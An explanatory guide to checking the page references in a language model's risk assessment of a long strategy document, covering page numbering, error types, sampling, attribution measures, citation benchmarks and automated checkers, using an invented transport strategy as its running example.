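# Spot-checking a language model's page-referenced risk assessment of a long strategy document

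## What a page-referenced risk assessment contains and how it can be wrong

A page-referenced risk assessment is a list of risks drawn from one document. Each entry gives the pages it is based on and usually rates how serious the risk is. Auditors and consultants write these lists by hand, but a language model can draft one in minutes if someone uploads a 50-page strategy as a PDF and asks for the main risks with page references. The result looks finished, but nobody has yet checked it against the strategy.

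The page references let a reviewer quickly compare the list with the document, but they also make the list look checked when it isn't. *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software that verifies page references, argues that an invented claim with a plausible page number is more dangerous than one with no reference, because a reviewer who trusts the number may act on the claim.

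### How the pages reach the model

A PDF file holds instructions for drawing pages, which software has to convert into input a model can read. The software can extract the text stored in the file or, for a model that accepts images, make an image of each page. The large providers now do both. Anthropic's *PDF support*, a developer documentation page for its Claude models, describes a system that converts each page to an image and provides the page's extracted text alongside it. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same pairing. According to Google's *Document understanding*, the company's models have received both a PDF's embedded text and its page images since Gemini 3.

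A user can give a model a long strategy document in a single request. Anthropic estimates that the text of a page takes 1,500 to 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), so a 50-page strategy comes to 75,000 to 150,000 tokens, plus the images. Anthropic accepts up to 600 pages per request, or 100 if the model can hold less than a million tokens at once.

Other ways of submitting the document can lose material. When a developer sends the strategy as a Word file, OpenAI's interface extracts only the text, so the charts never reach the model. OpenAI advises converting such files to PDF first. The Claude app also extracts only the text from files stored in a project, except for PDFs that combine text and images. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, passes on only the parsed text when the chosen model cannot accept images. The model may therefore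 never receive a budget chart, and the finished list of risks may not show that anything was missing.

A correct statement also doesn't prove that the model found it on the page. *PageRecall* (2026), a study of how well systems select pages when they answer questions from research literature, describes one question about an equation that the extracted text never contained. As the researchers revised their prompts, the system answered the question correctly, then wrongly, then correctly again.

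### Printed page numbers and file positions

"Page 31" can mean the page with 31 in its footer or the 31st page of the file. W3C, the web standards body, notes that front matter commonly carries Roman numerals, that the page printed "1" may be the fifth or sixth in the document, and that appendices may start again at "A-1". A PDF can contain page labels, which tell the viewing program which number to display for each page, but many files lack them. *PDF-UX* (Wyatt, 2024), an article for the industry's PDF Association, reported that five popular Word-to-PDF converters, LibreOffice and Apple Pages all failed to write any labels. Some may have improved since, but a strategy drafted in Word could well have none. The viewer then counts from the cover, so its page numbers can differ from the printed ones. Adobe's *Renumber pages in PDFs* explains how to correct the numbering by hand.

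Some products have a built-in citation function, in which software attaches the location of a quoted passage to the answer. The function described in Anthropic's *Citations* counts pages from 1 at the start of the file, regardless of the numbers in the footers. It gives the end of a range as the page after the last one, so a passage on page 5 comes back as "start 5, end 6", and a program that prints both numbers unchanged adds an extra page to the range. The function cannot cite images or scans without extractable text, and Anthropic does not guarantee a citation for every item a user asks for. Without such a function, the model writes "p. 31" as ordinary text, and the reader cannot tell which numbering it follows. The quickest remedy is to look up one heading that the assessment cites and note the difference between the cited page number and the one where the heading appears. The same correction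 works only while the numbering is continuous, so an appendix may need a different one.

Even the material researchers use to grade systems can contain wrong page numbers. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026), a study of systems that search documents before answering, describes an answer key that gave page 33 for a definition of "personal data" that is on page 3 of the file, and page 45 for a list of purchasing methods that is on page 62. The paper does not identify the cause. Front matter cannot explain the error in the definition's page number, because covers and contents pages make a page's position in the file higher than its printed number, and here the position is lower.

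A correct finding can also have the wrong page number because the number comes from another version of the document. *PageRecall* describes a case where an annotator took page numbers from a revision that the researchers could not obtain. Strategy documents go through drafts too, so whoever checks the assessment needs the same file that the user uploaded.

### One entry, taken apart

Consider an invented transport authority with an invented 50-page strategy. A model processes the PDF and returns an assessment of 20 risks. One entry reads, in full:

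> The plan depends on a grant not yet awarded (p. 31); severity high.

Printed page 31 of the invented strategy contains two relevant sentences: the plan depends on a state grant of €40 million, and the authority has applied for the grant and expects a decision in the spring. A cover and three pages of front matter precede printed page 1, so the passage is on the 35th page of the file. A reader who types 31 into a viewer without page labels lands on printed page 27 and may wrongly conclude that the model made up the grant.

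The short entry combines a factual claim, a page reference, an inference and a rating. "The plan depends on a grant not yet awarded" is the factual claim, which a reader can check against the document on its own. "P. 31" is the page reference. The inference is that the open decision amounts to a risk. Page 31 mentions an application and a date, and the model's output adds the possible shortfall, which is a reasonable inference here. "Severity high" is the rating, which assumes some scale and some view of what would happen if the ministry refused.

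Only the claim and its page reference can be checked directly against the document. One claim and one page cited for it form a claim–page pair, the unit Qian and colleagues also use. The grant entry contains one pair. Other entries in the invented assessment contain four or five, because a risk such as late tram deliveries may draw a date, a supplier and a price from different pages. The 20 risks contain 60 pairs, an average of three each, and this total excludes the 20 inferences and 20 ratings.

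### Six kinds of error

The table shows what can go wrong, using the invented strategy. Each row is a separate supposition, so the errors need not occur together.

| Error | Invented example | What the cited page reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Right claim, wrong page | "The plan depends on a grant not yet awarded (p. 13)"; page 13 deals with bus fares | Page 13 lacks the claim; the reader still has to find page 31 |
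| Partly supported claim | "The grant is not yet awarded, and the ministry has already postponed its decision once (p. 31)" | The postponement is absent |
| Altered figure | "The plan depends on a grant of €400 million (p. 31)" | The figure on the page is €40 million |
| Invented claim | "The ministry refused an earlier application (p. 31)"; no page mentions a refusal | Page 31 lacks the claim; other pages remain open |
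| Missing risk | The lease on the only tram depot ends before the new trams arrive (p. 44), and no entry mentions it | Nothing, since there is no reference to follow |
| Unsound rating | "Severity high", although an approved loan described on p. 38 would replace the grant | Some of the facts behind the rating, but not the loan |

Checking the cited page can therefore expose the errors in the first four rows, provided the reader compares the whole claim with the page and not just its topic. Altered figures are the easiest to miss because everything around the number is right. They can simply be misreadings. *PageRecall* lists misread numbers from densely formatted tables among the main reasons for wrong answers involving tables in the development cases it inspected.

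When a claim isn't on the cited page, the model may have invented it or cited the wrong page for a correct claim. The checker has to search the rest of the document to know whether to correct the page number or remove the claim. Qian and colleagues' software makes this distinction by proposing a new page when it finds the evidence nearby and removing the claim otherwise.

Their test set gives a rough idea of how often each error occurs. It contains 928 claim–page pairs, 610 of them with planted errors, in proportions modelled on the mistakes language models make unprompted. Of the 610, 362 are correct claims attributed to the wrong page, 113 are partly supported, 82 are invented and 53 have an altered name or number. The pairs come from questions about scanned business and legal documents, so a risk assessment may show a different mix. The test set excludes missing risks and unsound ratings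 because they are not properties of a claim–page pair.

Even when the cited page supports a claim, another page may contradict it. *AI Document Summaries*, Lojo's guide for companies that use such tools, points out that a citation to one paragraph cannot rule this out. If page 40 of the invented strategy reported that the ministry had approved the grant after all, page 31 would still support the claim word for word.

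### References to outside works

The references discussed so far point to pages in a document that the user supplied. A false one leads to a real page with the wrong content, unless the page number exceeds the length of the document. With references to outside works, such as articles, court rulings or press releases, the work itself may not exist, so checking them starts with a search. Fortune (2026) describes a tool from GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, which searches the open web and academic databases to confirm that a cited paper is real.

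GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that 5 of the 45 citations in an October 2025 KPMG report on customer experience and AI were accurate, 28 distorted a real source, and 12 were too vague to judge. These figures have little bearing on page references to an uploaded strategy, because the model has the strategy's pages to work from. When a model garbles the title of a press release, it has often had to reconstruct the title from memory or loose search results.

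### Accuracy, coverage and samples

Two measures describe how good an assessment is, and an assessment can score well on one and badly on the other. Citation accuracy, which research papers call citation precision, is the share of claim–page pairs in which the page fully supports the claim. If 54 of the 60 pairs in the invented assessment meet that standard, its citation accuracy is 90%. Coverage, which papers call recall, is the share of the document's important risks that the assessment includes. If careful readers of the invented strategy would agree on 25 important risks and the assessment includes 15 of them, its coverage is 60%. An assessment with only the entry about the grant would score 100% on citation accuracy and 4% on coverage.

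Accuracy is much easier to measure than coverage, because the 60 pairs are already available to count. To measure coverage, somebody has to go back to the strategy and establish what the list should have contained. In tests, the accuracy of page references varies a good deal with the task and the model.

A reader who does not want to check all 60 pairs can check a random sample, in which every pair has the same chance of selection. To draw one, the reader can number the pairs from 1 to 60 and let a random-number generator pick. The first five pairs on the list are not a random sample, and checking only those could mislead because a model may be more reliable on a document's opening pages than on its annexes. The five most alarming pairs are not a random sample either. Checking them can be sensible, but the result is not dependable evidence about the rest.

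A sample leaves some pairs unread, so finding no errors in it does not mean the error rate is zero. The 95% upper bound is the highest error rate still compatible with the checks, calculated by a method that is right at least 95% of the time. If one pair in ten were wrong in a very long list, fifty random checks would all come out clean only about once in 200 attempts, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. If one pair in fifty were wrong, the same result would occur more than a third of the time, so the checks could not rule that rate out. The 95% describes how often the method succeeds over many samples, not the chance that this particular assessment is sound.

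Qian and colleagues ran this kind of check on 1,554 suspected citation errors that none of their checking systems disputed. Two annotators examined a random sample of 50 and found that all were correctly labelled as errors. The researchers still report a range of 0 to 7.3% for the share of wrong labels (the textbook version of their formula gives 7.1%), and they calculate that as many as 113 labels in the whole group could still be wrong. Their range is two-sided, but its upper end can be used as an upper bound.

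Such a bound applies only to the list that was sampled. In the invented assessment, that list is the 60 claim–page pairs. The expiring depot lease is not among them, so checking all 60 would not reveal it.

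## When a cited page supports a claim, and how often it does

A reader who has opened page 31 of the invented strategy still needs a rule for deciding whether the page supports the model's claim. Google researchers Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) give a simple one in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They put "According to" and the source in front of a statement and ask whether an ordinary reader would agree with the result. "According to page 31, the plan depends on a grant not yet awarded" passes, so page 31 supports that claim, but "According to page 31, the ministry has already postponed its decision once" fails.

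The researchers' framework, "Attributable to Identified Sources", requires a statement to make sense by itself. A checker can't compare "He was 25 years old" with a source without knowing who he was and when, so the checker first writes out the full meaning. In the researchers' example, it is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. In a list of risks, an entry that reads "It expires in 2028 (p. 19)" under the heading "Operating contract" would become "The operating contract expires in 2028". The date of the source also matters, so a strategy dated January supports "not yet awarded" as of January, even if the ministry paid out in June.

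A source can support a statement without containing it word for word. The paragraph about Harrison gives his date of birth and the album's release date, and the reader must subtract one from the other. Rashkin and colleagues list a harder example, in which a text gives the running times of three films and the statement gives 558 minutes for the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is right, but the reader must already know that these three films make up the trilogy and must assume that all the times are for the cinema versions. The definition doesn't set the required level of confidence, so a checker should choose one and use it for all 60 pairs. Accepting plain arithmetic but no outside knowledge is a workable rule for a strategy document.

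The test does not measure whether the source is right. If page 31 of the strategy gives the wrong size for the grant, it still supports a claim that repeats the figure.

Later researchers turned this kind of judgement into scores called citation precision and citation recall. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines precision as the share of cited passages that contain information relevant to the statement. Recall is a grade for all the cited passages together: 1 if they fully support the statement, 0.5 if they support part of it and 0 if they don't support it. If the claim about the grant cited pages 13 and 31, its recall would be 1 but its precision would be 50%, because page 13 deals with bus fares. This precision is more lenient than citation accuracy as defined earlier, which requires the whole claim to be on the page. Recall here doesn't measure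 whether the assessment missed any risks. A vendor's "90% precision" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the vendor used.

### Truth, support and use

Someone checking a reference may want to know whether the claim is true of the whole document, whether the cited page supports it, or whether the model used that page. The answers can differ, because the model may cite the wrong page for a true claim or cite a page that supports a claim it took from somewhere else.

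Long documents repeat facts, which makes it hard to establish which copy a model used. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a report on an election in which 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in the past. The figure appears in a chart and in the running text on page 7, and again in both forms on page 34. A model that answers "92%" and cites page 7 has cited a page that supports its answer, whichever copy it used.

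The researchers covered parts of the pages to test what the models' answers depended on. They used questions that four models had answered correctly, between 25 and 32 per model, where the input contained a second copy of the fact. When they covered only the location in the answer key, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy they had found, 20% to 53% stayed correct. Many answers therefore depended on the document, even though covering one location had made that location look unnecessary. The researchers point out that the experiment can't identify which copy a model read.

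Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if it reflects what the model relied on. A citation is post-rationalized if the model answers from what it already knows and then attaches a source that fits. They found that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control to an existing method and found that roughly one citation in seven was post-rationalized on questions drawn from Wikipedia. Training that rewarded correct answers didn't lower the rate. Both studies tested systems that search for passages before answering, so neither figure applies to an uploaded strategy document.

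*PageRecall* shows that a model can cite the right page without having read it. Seven times, the model correctly cited a page whose text the software had withheld. It could do this because it had received a list of table and figure captions with their page numbers.

For someone reviewing a risk assessment, the cited page matters more than how the model reached the claim. If page 31 shows that the grant is still open, the reader can rely on that page. The hand check below therefore tests whether the cited page supports the claim and, where possible, whether the claim is true across the whole document. It can't show what the model used to reach the claim.

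If a cited page doesn't support a claim, that is only weak evidence that the claim is false. In *PageRecall*, a model compared 67 answers or parts of answers with the text of the pages they cited and found support for only 39. Yet 15 of the 16 unsupported multiple-choice answers were correct, a slightly higher share than among the supported ones (22 of 25). The sample is small and the model was checking its own answers, but the result is a good reason to look for support elsewhere before striking out a claim.

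### Checking one pair by hand

1. **Isolate the claim.** Write it as one complete sentence, with names in place of "it" and "they". Leave out the rating and the inference that the fact amounts to a risk. If the sentence contains two facts from different pages, split it.
2. **Open the page.** Use the file that the model received and settle which page numbering the reference follows. Versions matter more than one might think. In *PageRecall*, the pages given for tables and figures matched the official copies of research papers in 59 of 82 cases, but matched preprints of such papers only about 41% of the time.
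3. **Find the passage that comes closest to the claim.** Look at tables, charts and footnotes as well as the running text, since a text search misses words inside images.
4. **Compare figures, dates and qualifiers.** Check the unit, the year and what the number counts. Words such as "up to", "planned" and "subject to" are part of the claim or part of what it has left out.
5. **Read the surrounding text.** The heading and the paragraphs on either side show whether the passage describes the adopted plan, an option the authority rejected or the situation ten years ago.
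6. **If the claim is absent, look on nearby pages, then search the document.** In the invented strategy, a difference of four pages would point to the numbering.
7. **Record a verdict.** Write down "supported", "partly supported", "on another page" (with its number) or "not found", and copy the words that decided it, so that a second person can disagree with something specific.

Only "supported" counts towards citation accuracy, but a cited page can be right even if the checker would have chosen a different one. Yuan and colleagues found a second location for a required fact in 19.5% of 154 questions about long PDFs, and two human reviewers found signs that the true share is nearer 30%. In a larger pooled sample, 54% of questions about financial reports had a second location, against 4% of those about tutorial slides. A strategy with an executive summary, a budget table and a chapter on funding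 probably repeats facts more like the financial reports do.

### Hard cases in the invented strategy

Suppose the entry on the grant had cited page 9, a timetable with the line "State grant: decision expected in March". The words "not yet awarded" don't appear there, but a reasonable reader would infer them from the pending decision. The timetable doesn't show that the plan *depends* on the grant, though, since an authority can apply for money it could do without. The verdict for page 9 is therefore "partly supported", and page 31 remains the better reference.

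Another entry reads "The grant equals a quarter of the cost of the new trams (pp. 22, 31)". Page 22 gives the cost of the trams as €160 million, and page 31 gives the grant as €40 million. Neither page supports the sentence alone, so a checker who compared the whole sentence with each page would record two failures even though both references are correct. Rashkin and colleagues avoid this by allowing several parts of a source to support a statement together. A checker who counts claim–page pairs can avoid it by splitting the claim, checking the price against page 22 and the grant against page 31, and doing the division separately. If the model had cited only page 31, the whole claim would be partly supported.

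A chart may only partly support a number cited from it. "Passenger numbers fell to 62 million in 2024 (p. 17)" refers to a bar chart. If "62" is printed above the bar, the page supports the number. If the chart has only grid lines at 60 and 70, a reader can confirm only "a little over 60 million", so the exact number is partly supported. The reader can then search the text for "62". In the test sample that Yuan and colleagues examined, 16 of the 30 questions with copies had one in another form, typically a sentence that restated a value from a chart. Under their rule for numbers, which is also useful here, "fully 92%" is a strict copy of "92%", while "about a third" is only a loose copy of "33%".

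The hardest case is a claim that the cited page supports but a later page qualifies. Suppose an entry reads "The authority will withdraw 12 bus routes in 2028 (p. 24)". Page 24 contains exactly that sentence, so the claim counts as supported. But page 26 adds that the withdrawals will go ahead only if the new tram line has opened, so the claim is wrong as a description of the strategy. The record should contain both findings. Checking several pages around every reference would mean reading the whole strategy, so it makes sense to do this only for claims that a decision depends on. For other claims, it makes sense to search the file for the main term, here "routes".

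### CiteVQA

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, May 2026) is the large test closest to this situation. It gave 20 models 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs in English and Chinese, averaging 40.6 pages. Just over half the questions concerned a single document. The others came with several documents, some of them irrelevant. Each model had to answer the question and locate its evidence with a page number, counted from the start of the file, and the coordinates of a box around a complete paragraph, table, image or note.

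The researchers built the answer key mostly with software. Language-model agents collected related passages from the documents, and a model wrote questions from them. Another model then had to answer each question from those passages alone, to confirm that the evidence was sufficient. The researchers dropped questions that a model could answer without any document. Finally, they hid the pieces of evidence one at a time and labelled a piece crucial if the model could no longer answer correctly without it. Human experts reviewed 200 of the resulting items and rated the evidence 4.91 out of 5 on average.

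The main score, Strict Attributed Accuracy, is the share of questions on which both the answer and its source are right. An answer counts as right if a second model, acting as judge, scores it at least 4 out of 5. Its source counts as right if the judge scores the marked regions at least 4 out of 5 for how well they support the answer, or if the boxes match at least 60% of the crucial pieces. A box matches if its overlap with the correct box is at least half of the total area the two cover.

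The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 76.0. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest grade for answers, 87.1, but scored only 59.0 when the source also had to be right. The page-finding rate in the table, which Ma and colleagues report in their appendix, is the share of pages with crucial evidence that appeared among the pages the model cited.

| Model | Answer grade (out of 100) | Answer and source right (%) | Page-finding rate (%) | Page-finding rate, single document (%) |
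|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 | 87.9 | 88.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.5 | 65.4 | 91.8 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 | 83.4 | 88.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 47.0 | 90.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.5 | 33.7 | 69.3 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 | 57.8 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 | 49.9 | 50.0 |

GPT-5.4's score of 87.1 is an average grade converted to a scale of 100, while its 59.0 is the percentage of questions it passed, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how often it gave a good answer with a bad source. The breakdown of failures allows a rough estimate. Depending on the model, 34.8% to 51.7% of the failed questions had a good answer with evidence from the wrong page or the wrong element of the right page. (Answers with no box count as wrong-page failures.) Badly drawn boxes accounted for another 1% to 5%, and the remaining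 failures were wrong answers. GPT-5.4 failed on 41% of all questions. If its failures fall within the reported range, it gave a good answer with the wrong source on roughly 14% to 21% of all questions. The same calculation for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gives 8% to 12%.

In one of these failures, the question concerned hourly rates in the optional extension years of a contract. GPT-5.4 gave the correct rates, starting at $170 for a technical lead, but marked a different price table in which the rate for the first year was $145. A reader who checked that table would have concluded that the correct answer was wrong.

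### From exact passages to page numbers

CiteVQA is stricter than a check of page numbers. A model that cites the right page but marks the wrong paragraph can fail on the main score, even though "p. 31" would have been an adequate reference. The page-finding rates are therefore closer to what a reader of a risk assessment needs, and they rank the models differently. On single documents, Gemini 3 Flash Preview cited 92.8% of the needed pages but matched only 49.5% of the crucial pieces of evidence with its boxes. Four of the models in the table found between 88% and 93% of the needed pages, but their main scores on the same questions ranged from 49 to 76.

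Even so, a page-finding rate of 90% can overstate citation accuracy. The rate measures how many of the needed pages a model cited and ignores any wrong pages cited alongside them, so a model could raise it by citing more pages. The rate can also understate accuracy, because if a fact appears on two pages and the answer key lists only one, a model that cites the other gets no credit. Yuan and colleagues have not audited CiteVQA, but on a different set of long PDFs they found that this second problem lowered search tools' scores by 3 to 5 points overall, and that wrong page numbers in the answer key lowered them by another 5 to 10.

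Using a model as the judge adds some uncertainty. The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, was also one of the 20 models tested. On 200 samples, its average grades differed from those of human experts by at most 0.16 on the five-point scale. But the main score depends on whether each grade reaches 4, and two graders can have the same average while disagreeing about many individual answers. Automatic verdicts on page references are sometimes wrong. When two annotators examined 2,468 suspected errors that Qian and colleagues had collected, they confirmed only 1,909.

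The models also received different inputs. Google's models processed the PDFs directly, GPT-5.4 got full-size page images, and most of the open models got images reduced to at most 1,024 pixels a side. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B, its answer grade fell only from 72.3 to 66.8, while its main score fell from 22.5 to 11.8. Lower resolution may therefore explain part of the gap between open and commercial models. The result also suggests that a blurry scan can make an assessment's references much worse even when the assessment still sounds right.

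Layout made a difference too. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 85.0 on academic and technical documents, while no model scored above 63.3 on newspapers, magazines and similar publications. A strategy laid out like a magazine may be harder to cite than a plain one. In *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026), accuracy on raw PDFs also fell with document length, from 57% at 50–75 pages to 15% at 125–150.

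*DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, September 2026) gave 16 models single pages and asked them to mark the element that supports the answer. Without special training, even the models with more than 30 billion parameters rarely scored above 35%, and the smallest often stayed below 10%. Because the models could not choose a wrong page, these low scores reflect difficulty finding the right place on a page and are not evidence that models' page numbers are unreliable. Training on the researchers' data raised the scores of mid-sized models by more than 20 points.

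*PageRecall* describes a system, built by one developer, that used Claude Sonnet 5 to answer questions from research papers. In an early version, software chose four pages of each paper to show the model. When those pages included a correct one, 45 of the model's 48 citations (94%) gave the right page. In the 45 cases where the software left out the correct page, the model gave no citation 14 times, a wrong page 24 times and a right one 7 times. The developer then gave the model whole papers instead, which averaged 23.5 pages.

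Many products search a document and pass the model only some excerpts. A user can't tell from a normal-looking page number whether the excerpts included the right page, and the model in *PageRecall* usually gave a citation even when that page was missing. For a 50-page strategy, a product that gives the model the whole file is safer.

None of these tests involved asking a model for a list of risks. In CiteVQA, the model had to find fixed answers, whereas a model drafting an assessment chooses its own claims and can stick to passages it has located easily. But it also condenses more, and condensed claims lose qualifiers. A strong model given the whole strategy could plausibly cite the right page about nine times in ten, but this is an estimate from related tasks, and it doesn't measure whether the page supports every part of the claim.

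The estimate also comes from models that now have successors. CiteVQA included no Claude model, and its newest systems date from spring 2026. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the main score rose from 33.7 to 59.0 and the page-finding rate from 69.3% to 83.4%. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the main score rose from 47.0 to 76.0, but the page-finding rate fell from 90.3% to 87.9%. Newer models may therefore be much better at marking passages without being much better at choosing pages. *PageRecall* used a later model, but 48 citations by one system are too few to show a trend. *AttriSwarm* (2026) adds 1,236 newer test questions with both pages and boxes, drawn from computer science papers and slides, which researchers could use to measure the two skills separately.

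### Page references or passage references

A reader given only a page number has to search the whole page. Many developers prefer references to a single sentence or table because a correct one takes seconds to check. But in the results above, models cite the right page far more often than the right place on it.

Very fine references can also fail when the model reads the text correctly, because the evidence for a claim may be spread over several sentences. Wang and colleagues gave four models complete documents, cut into numbered pieces of 1 to 32 sentences, and had them cite the pieces by number. They compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text, so that longer pieces had no advantage from length alone. Citation quality was lowest with the shortest pieces. It peaked at 4 to 8 sentences in 12 of 16 comparisons, and at 16 or 32 in the other four. At the best length, citation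 quality was a median of 40% higher than with single sentences, or with the shortest pieces a comparison allowed, while the correctness of the answers hardly changed. In one example, one sentence names a person and a later one describes the family relationship, so neither is sufficient by itself.

The study tested text pieces rather than PDF pages, and used open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, so its results can't establish the best format for a current commercial model. A full page of prose has perhaps 20 to 30 sentences, close to the length of the study's longest pieces, where quality levelled off or declined. A paragraph seems about the right size because it is long enough to include the names and conditions a claim needs and short enough to read in half a minute.

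For a risk assessment, a sensible compromise is to ask the model for the page number and a short verbatim quotation. The entry on the state grant would then include "p. 31" and a few words from the relevant sentence. The reader can find the passage by searching the file for those words, whichever page numbering the model used. If the search finds nothing, the model may have altered the wording, but the search can also fail because of a line break or because the text is in a scan or chart.

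A reader who is given a quotation may stop at the quoted words and miss a condition in the next sentence, such as "subject to council approval". The checker should use the quotation to find the passage, then read the whole paragraph and judge the reference by the page itself. If the model misquotes page 31 but the page shows that the grant is open, the reference is good and only the quotation needs correcting.

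## Checking page references with software

Checking the 60 claim–page pairs in the invented assessment by hand takes about three hours, at three minutes each. Software can go through the same list in minutes, so the reader only has to check the pairs it flags. The tools range from a plain text search to systems that call a language model several times per claim.

### Searching for quotations and figures

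If the model has supplied a verbatim quotation with each page number, a short script can check whether each quotation appears on the cited page. A match shows that the words are there, but not that they support the claim. For example, page 31 of the invented strategy contains the words "a state grant of €40 million", but that wouldn't confirm a claim that the ministry has approved the grant.

A failed search is harder to interpret. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) had six models answer veterinary questions from research articles and back each claim with a short excerpt. Gemini 3.1 Pro copied 93% of its excerpts word for word from the cited lines, GPT-5.4 copied 80% and Mistral Small 4 copied 42%. Few of the excerpts that failed to match were invented. GPT-5.4 often shortened a passage with an ellipsis, and its rate rose to 93% once the search allowed for that. Most of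 the other failed excerpts differed only in formatting or paraphrased the source faithfully. The researchers used a second model to sort the failures, and it was right about 89% of the time on a hand-labelled sample. By its count, less than 2% of excerpts were fabricated for five of the six models, and about 14% for Mistral Small.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for detecting invented legal citations, includes instructions for checking quotations that lawyers have deliberately changed. If a lawyer writes "[W]here" to mark a changed capital, the checker leaves that word out of the search. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, the checker allows missing words but no altered ones.

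A more tolerant search produces fewer false alarms but misses more real changes. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses how new a research paper's ideas are, accepts a quotation if its word-overlap score exceeds 0.6. It withdraws any finding that a paper isn't new if the supporting quotation fails this test. At this threshold, a ten-word quotation containing "€400 million" instead of "€40 million" would probably pass, because nearly all the other words match.

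Figures need a separate, exact search. The script must treat "€40m", "EUR 40 million" and "40" under the heading "€ million" as the same amount, and even then a match can belong to a different budget item. A figure that appears nowhere in the document is more worth investigating, because the model has either altered it, calculated it or read it from a chart.

Similar wording on another page doesn't prove that the page supports the claim either. Qian and colleagues searched their test documents for further pages with nearly the same wording as the known evidence. Two annotators examined 76 of these pages and agreed that 60.5% contained fully equivalent evidence. The rest presumably repeated a name, a date or a phrase without the fact needed to support the claim.

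### Entailment checkers

An entailment checker is a program that estimates whether one text would lead a reader to accept another. It takes the text of the cited page and the claim, and returns a score. The user chooses the score at which a claim counts as supported. These programs are usually small language models trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled. They need little computing power, and the same input normally produces the same score.

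Five such checkers reached between 72.8% and 83.9% accuracy on the 928 test pairs described earlier, but a program that flagged everything would score 66%, because two-thirds of the pairs contain a planted error. The most accurate checker, HHEM, wrongly flagged more than a third of the correct references, and another, AlignScore, wrongly flagged two-thirds of them. All five checkers received only the text that software had extracted from scanned pages, so they lacked anything lost in the extraction.

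An automatic scorer that does well on one collection of texts may do poorly on another. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight automatic scorers with human judgements on four sets of cited answers. It measured the chance that a scorer ranks a random supported statement above a random unsupported one, so guessing gives 0.5. A standard entailment model reached 0.90 on short factual answers, the best result on that set, but only 0.53 on a set of long answers. BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word for similar meaning, scored 0.69 on the short answers and 0.91 on the long ones.

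Long answers can't fully explain the entailment model's failure, because it came first again, with 0.80, on a separate set that also had long answers but short cited passages. Long cited passages remain a possible cause, since those in the set where it failed ran to about 320 words. A full page of a strategy document is often at least that long, which is a reason to distrust vendor scores from short passages.

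MiniCheck, a program built to compare claims with sources, was the most consistent of the eight scorers. It scored 0.88 on the short answers and 0.85 on the long ones, but 0.58 on a set of expert questions where no scorer exceeded 0.62. Ding and colleagues also tried choosing the scorer with the best average on three sets and using it on the fourth. On average, the chosen scorer was 0.17 below the best one for that set. Anyone who wants to use such a program on strategy documents should first test it on claim-and-source pairs that a person has already checked, taken from similar documents.

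### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can do the same job if it is given the claim, the page and a request for a verdict. It needs no special training and can explain its answer. In the comparison by Ding and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four sets, always better than guessing. But it cost about 100 times as much as the automatic scorers, and 15% of its answers contained no usable score.

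The main weakness of a simple prompt is that models accept too many unsupported claims. Qian and colleagues gave three leading models one direct request for each pair of claim and citation, together with the cited page. The models were 82% to 88% accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 22.8% of the unsupported pairs, and GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 14.9%. A checklist prompt, which made the model go through the claim step by step, raised Claude's accuracy from 81.8% to 88.6% but hardly changed the accuracy of the other two.

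### How AtomCite checks a reference

AtomCite, the software that Qian and colleagues published in September 2026, divides the work into five steps:

1. Parse the answer. Fixed rules find the page references, including ranges and footnotes, and turn the text into claim–page pairs.
2. Gather the evidence. For each pair the software fetches the image and the extracted text of the cited page, along with up to two pages on either side.
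3. Check text and image separately. One model call compares the claim with the page's text and another compares it with the image. Only the cited page counts towards the verdict. If the claim fails, the software searches the neighbouring pages for a better reference.
4. Combine the results. When one check confirms the claim and the other finds it false, the software marks the pair as inconsistent. In milder disagreements the image check prevails.
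5. Correct the answer. Supported claims stay, and claims that a neighbouring page supports get a new page number. The software removes other unsupported claims, but keeps and flags the inconsistent ones.

The image is preferred because text extraction drops stamps and handwriting and scrambles tables, so a fact can be visible on the page but missing from the extracted text. When the two checks disagreed in this milder way and one of them confirmed the claim, the image check was right in 77% to 87% of cases. The researchers also tried a stricter rule that let either check reject a claim, and accuracy with Gemini fell from 93.7% to 86.3%.

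Splitting claims more finely made the results worse. In one variant, the software broke each claim into smaller facts and accepted the claim only if every fact passed. It wrongly flagged about 10% of true claims containing one fact, 31% of those with two and 79% of those with three or more. If it had made independent mistakes on 10% of facts, the last two rates would have been only 19% and 27%, so the fragments must have been harder to check than whole claims, perhaps because they had lost their context. Splitting a sentence still makes sense when its facts come from different pages, but splitting a claim that one page covers gains little and produces many false alarms.

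The two-page search range can be too narrow when printed page numbers differ from file positions. In the invented strategy they differ by four, so software that counts from the cover would miss the passage about the grant and remove a correct claim. Anyone using such a tool has to convert the page numbers first.

### Results on planted errors

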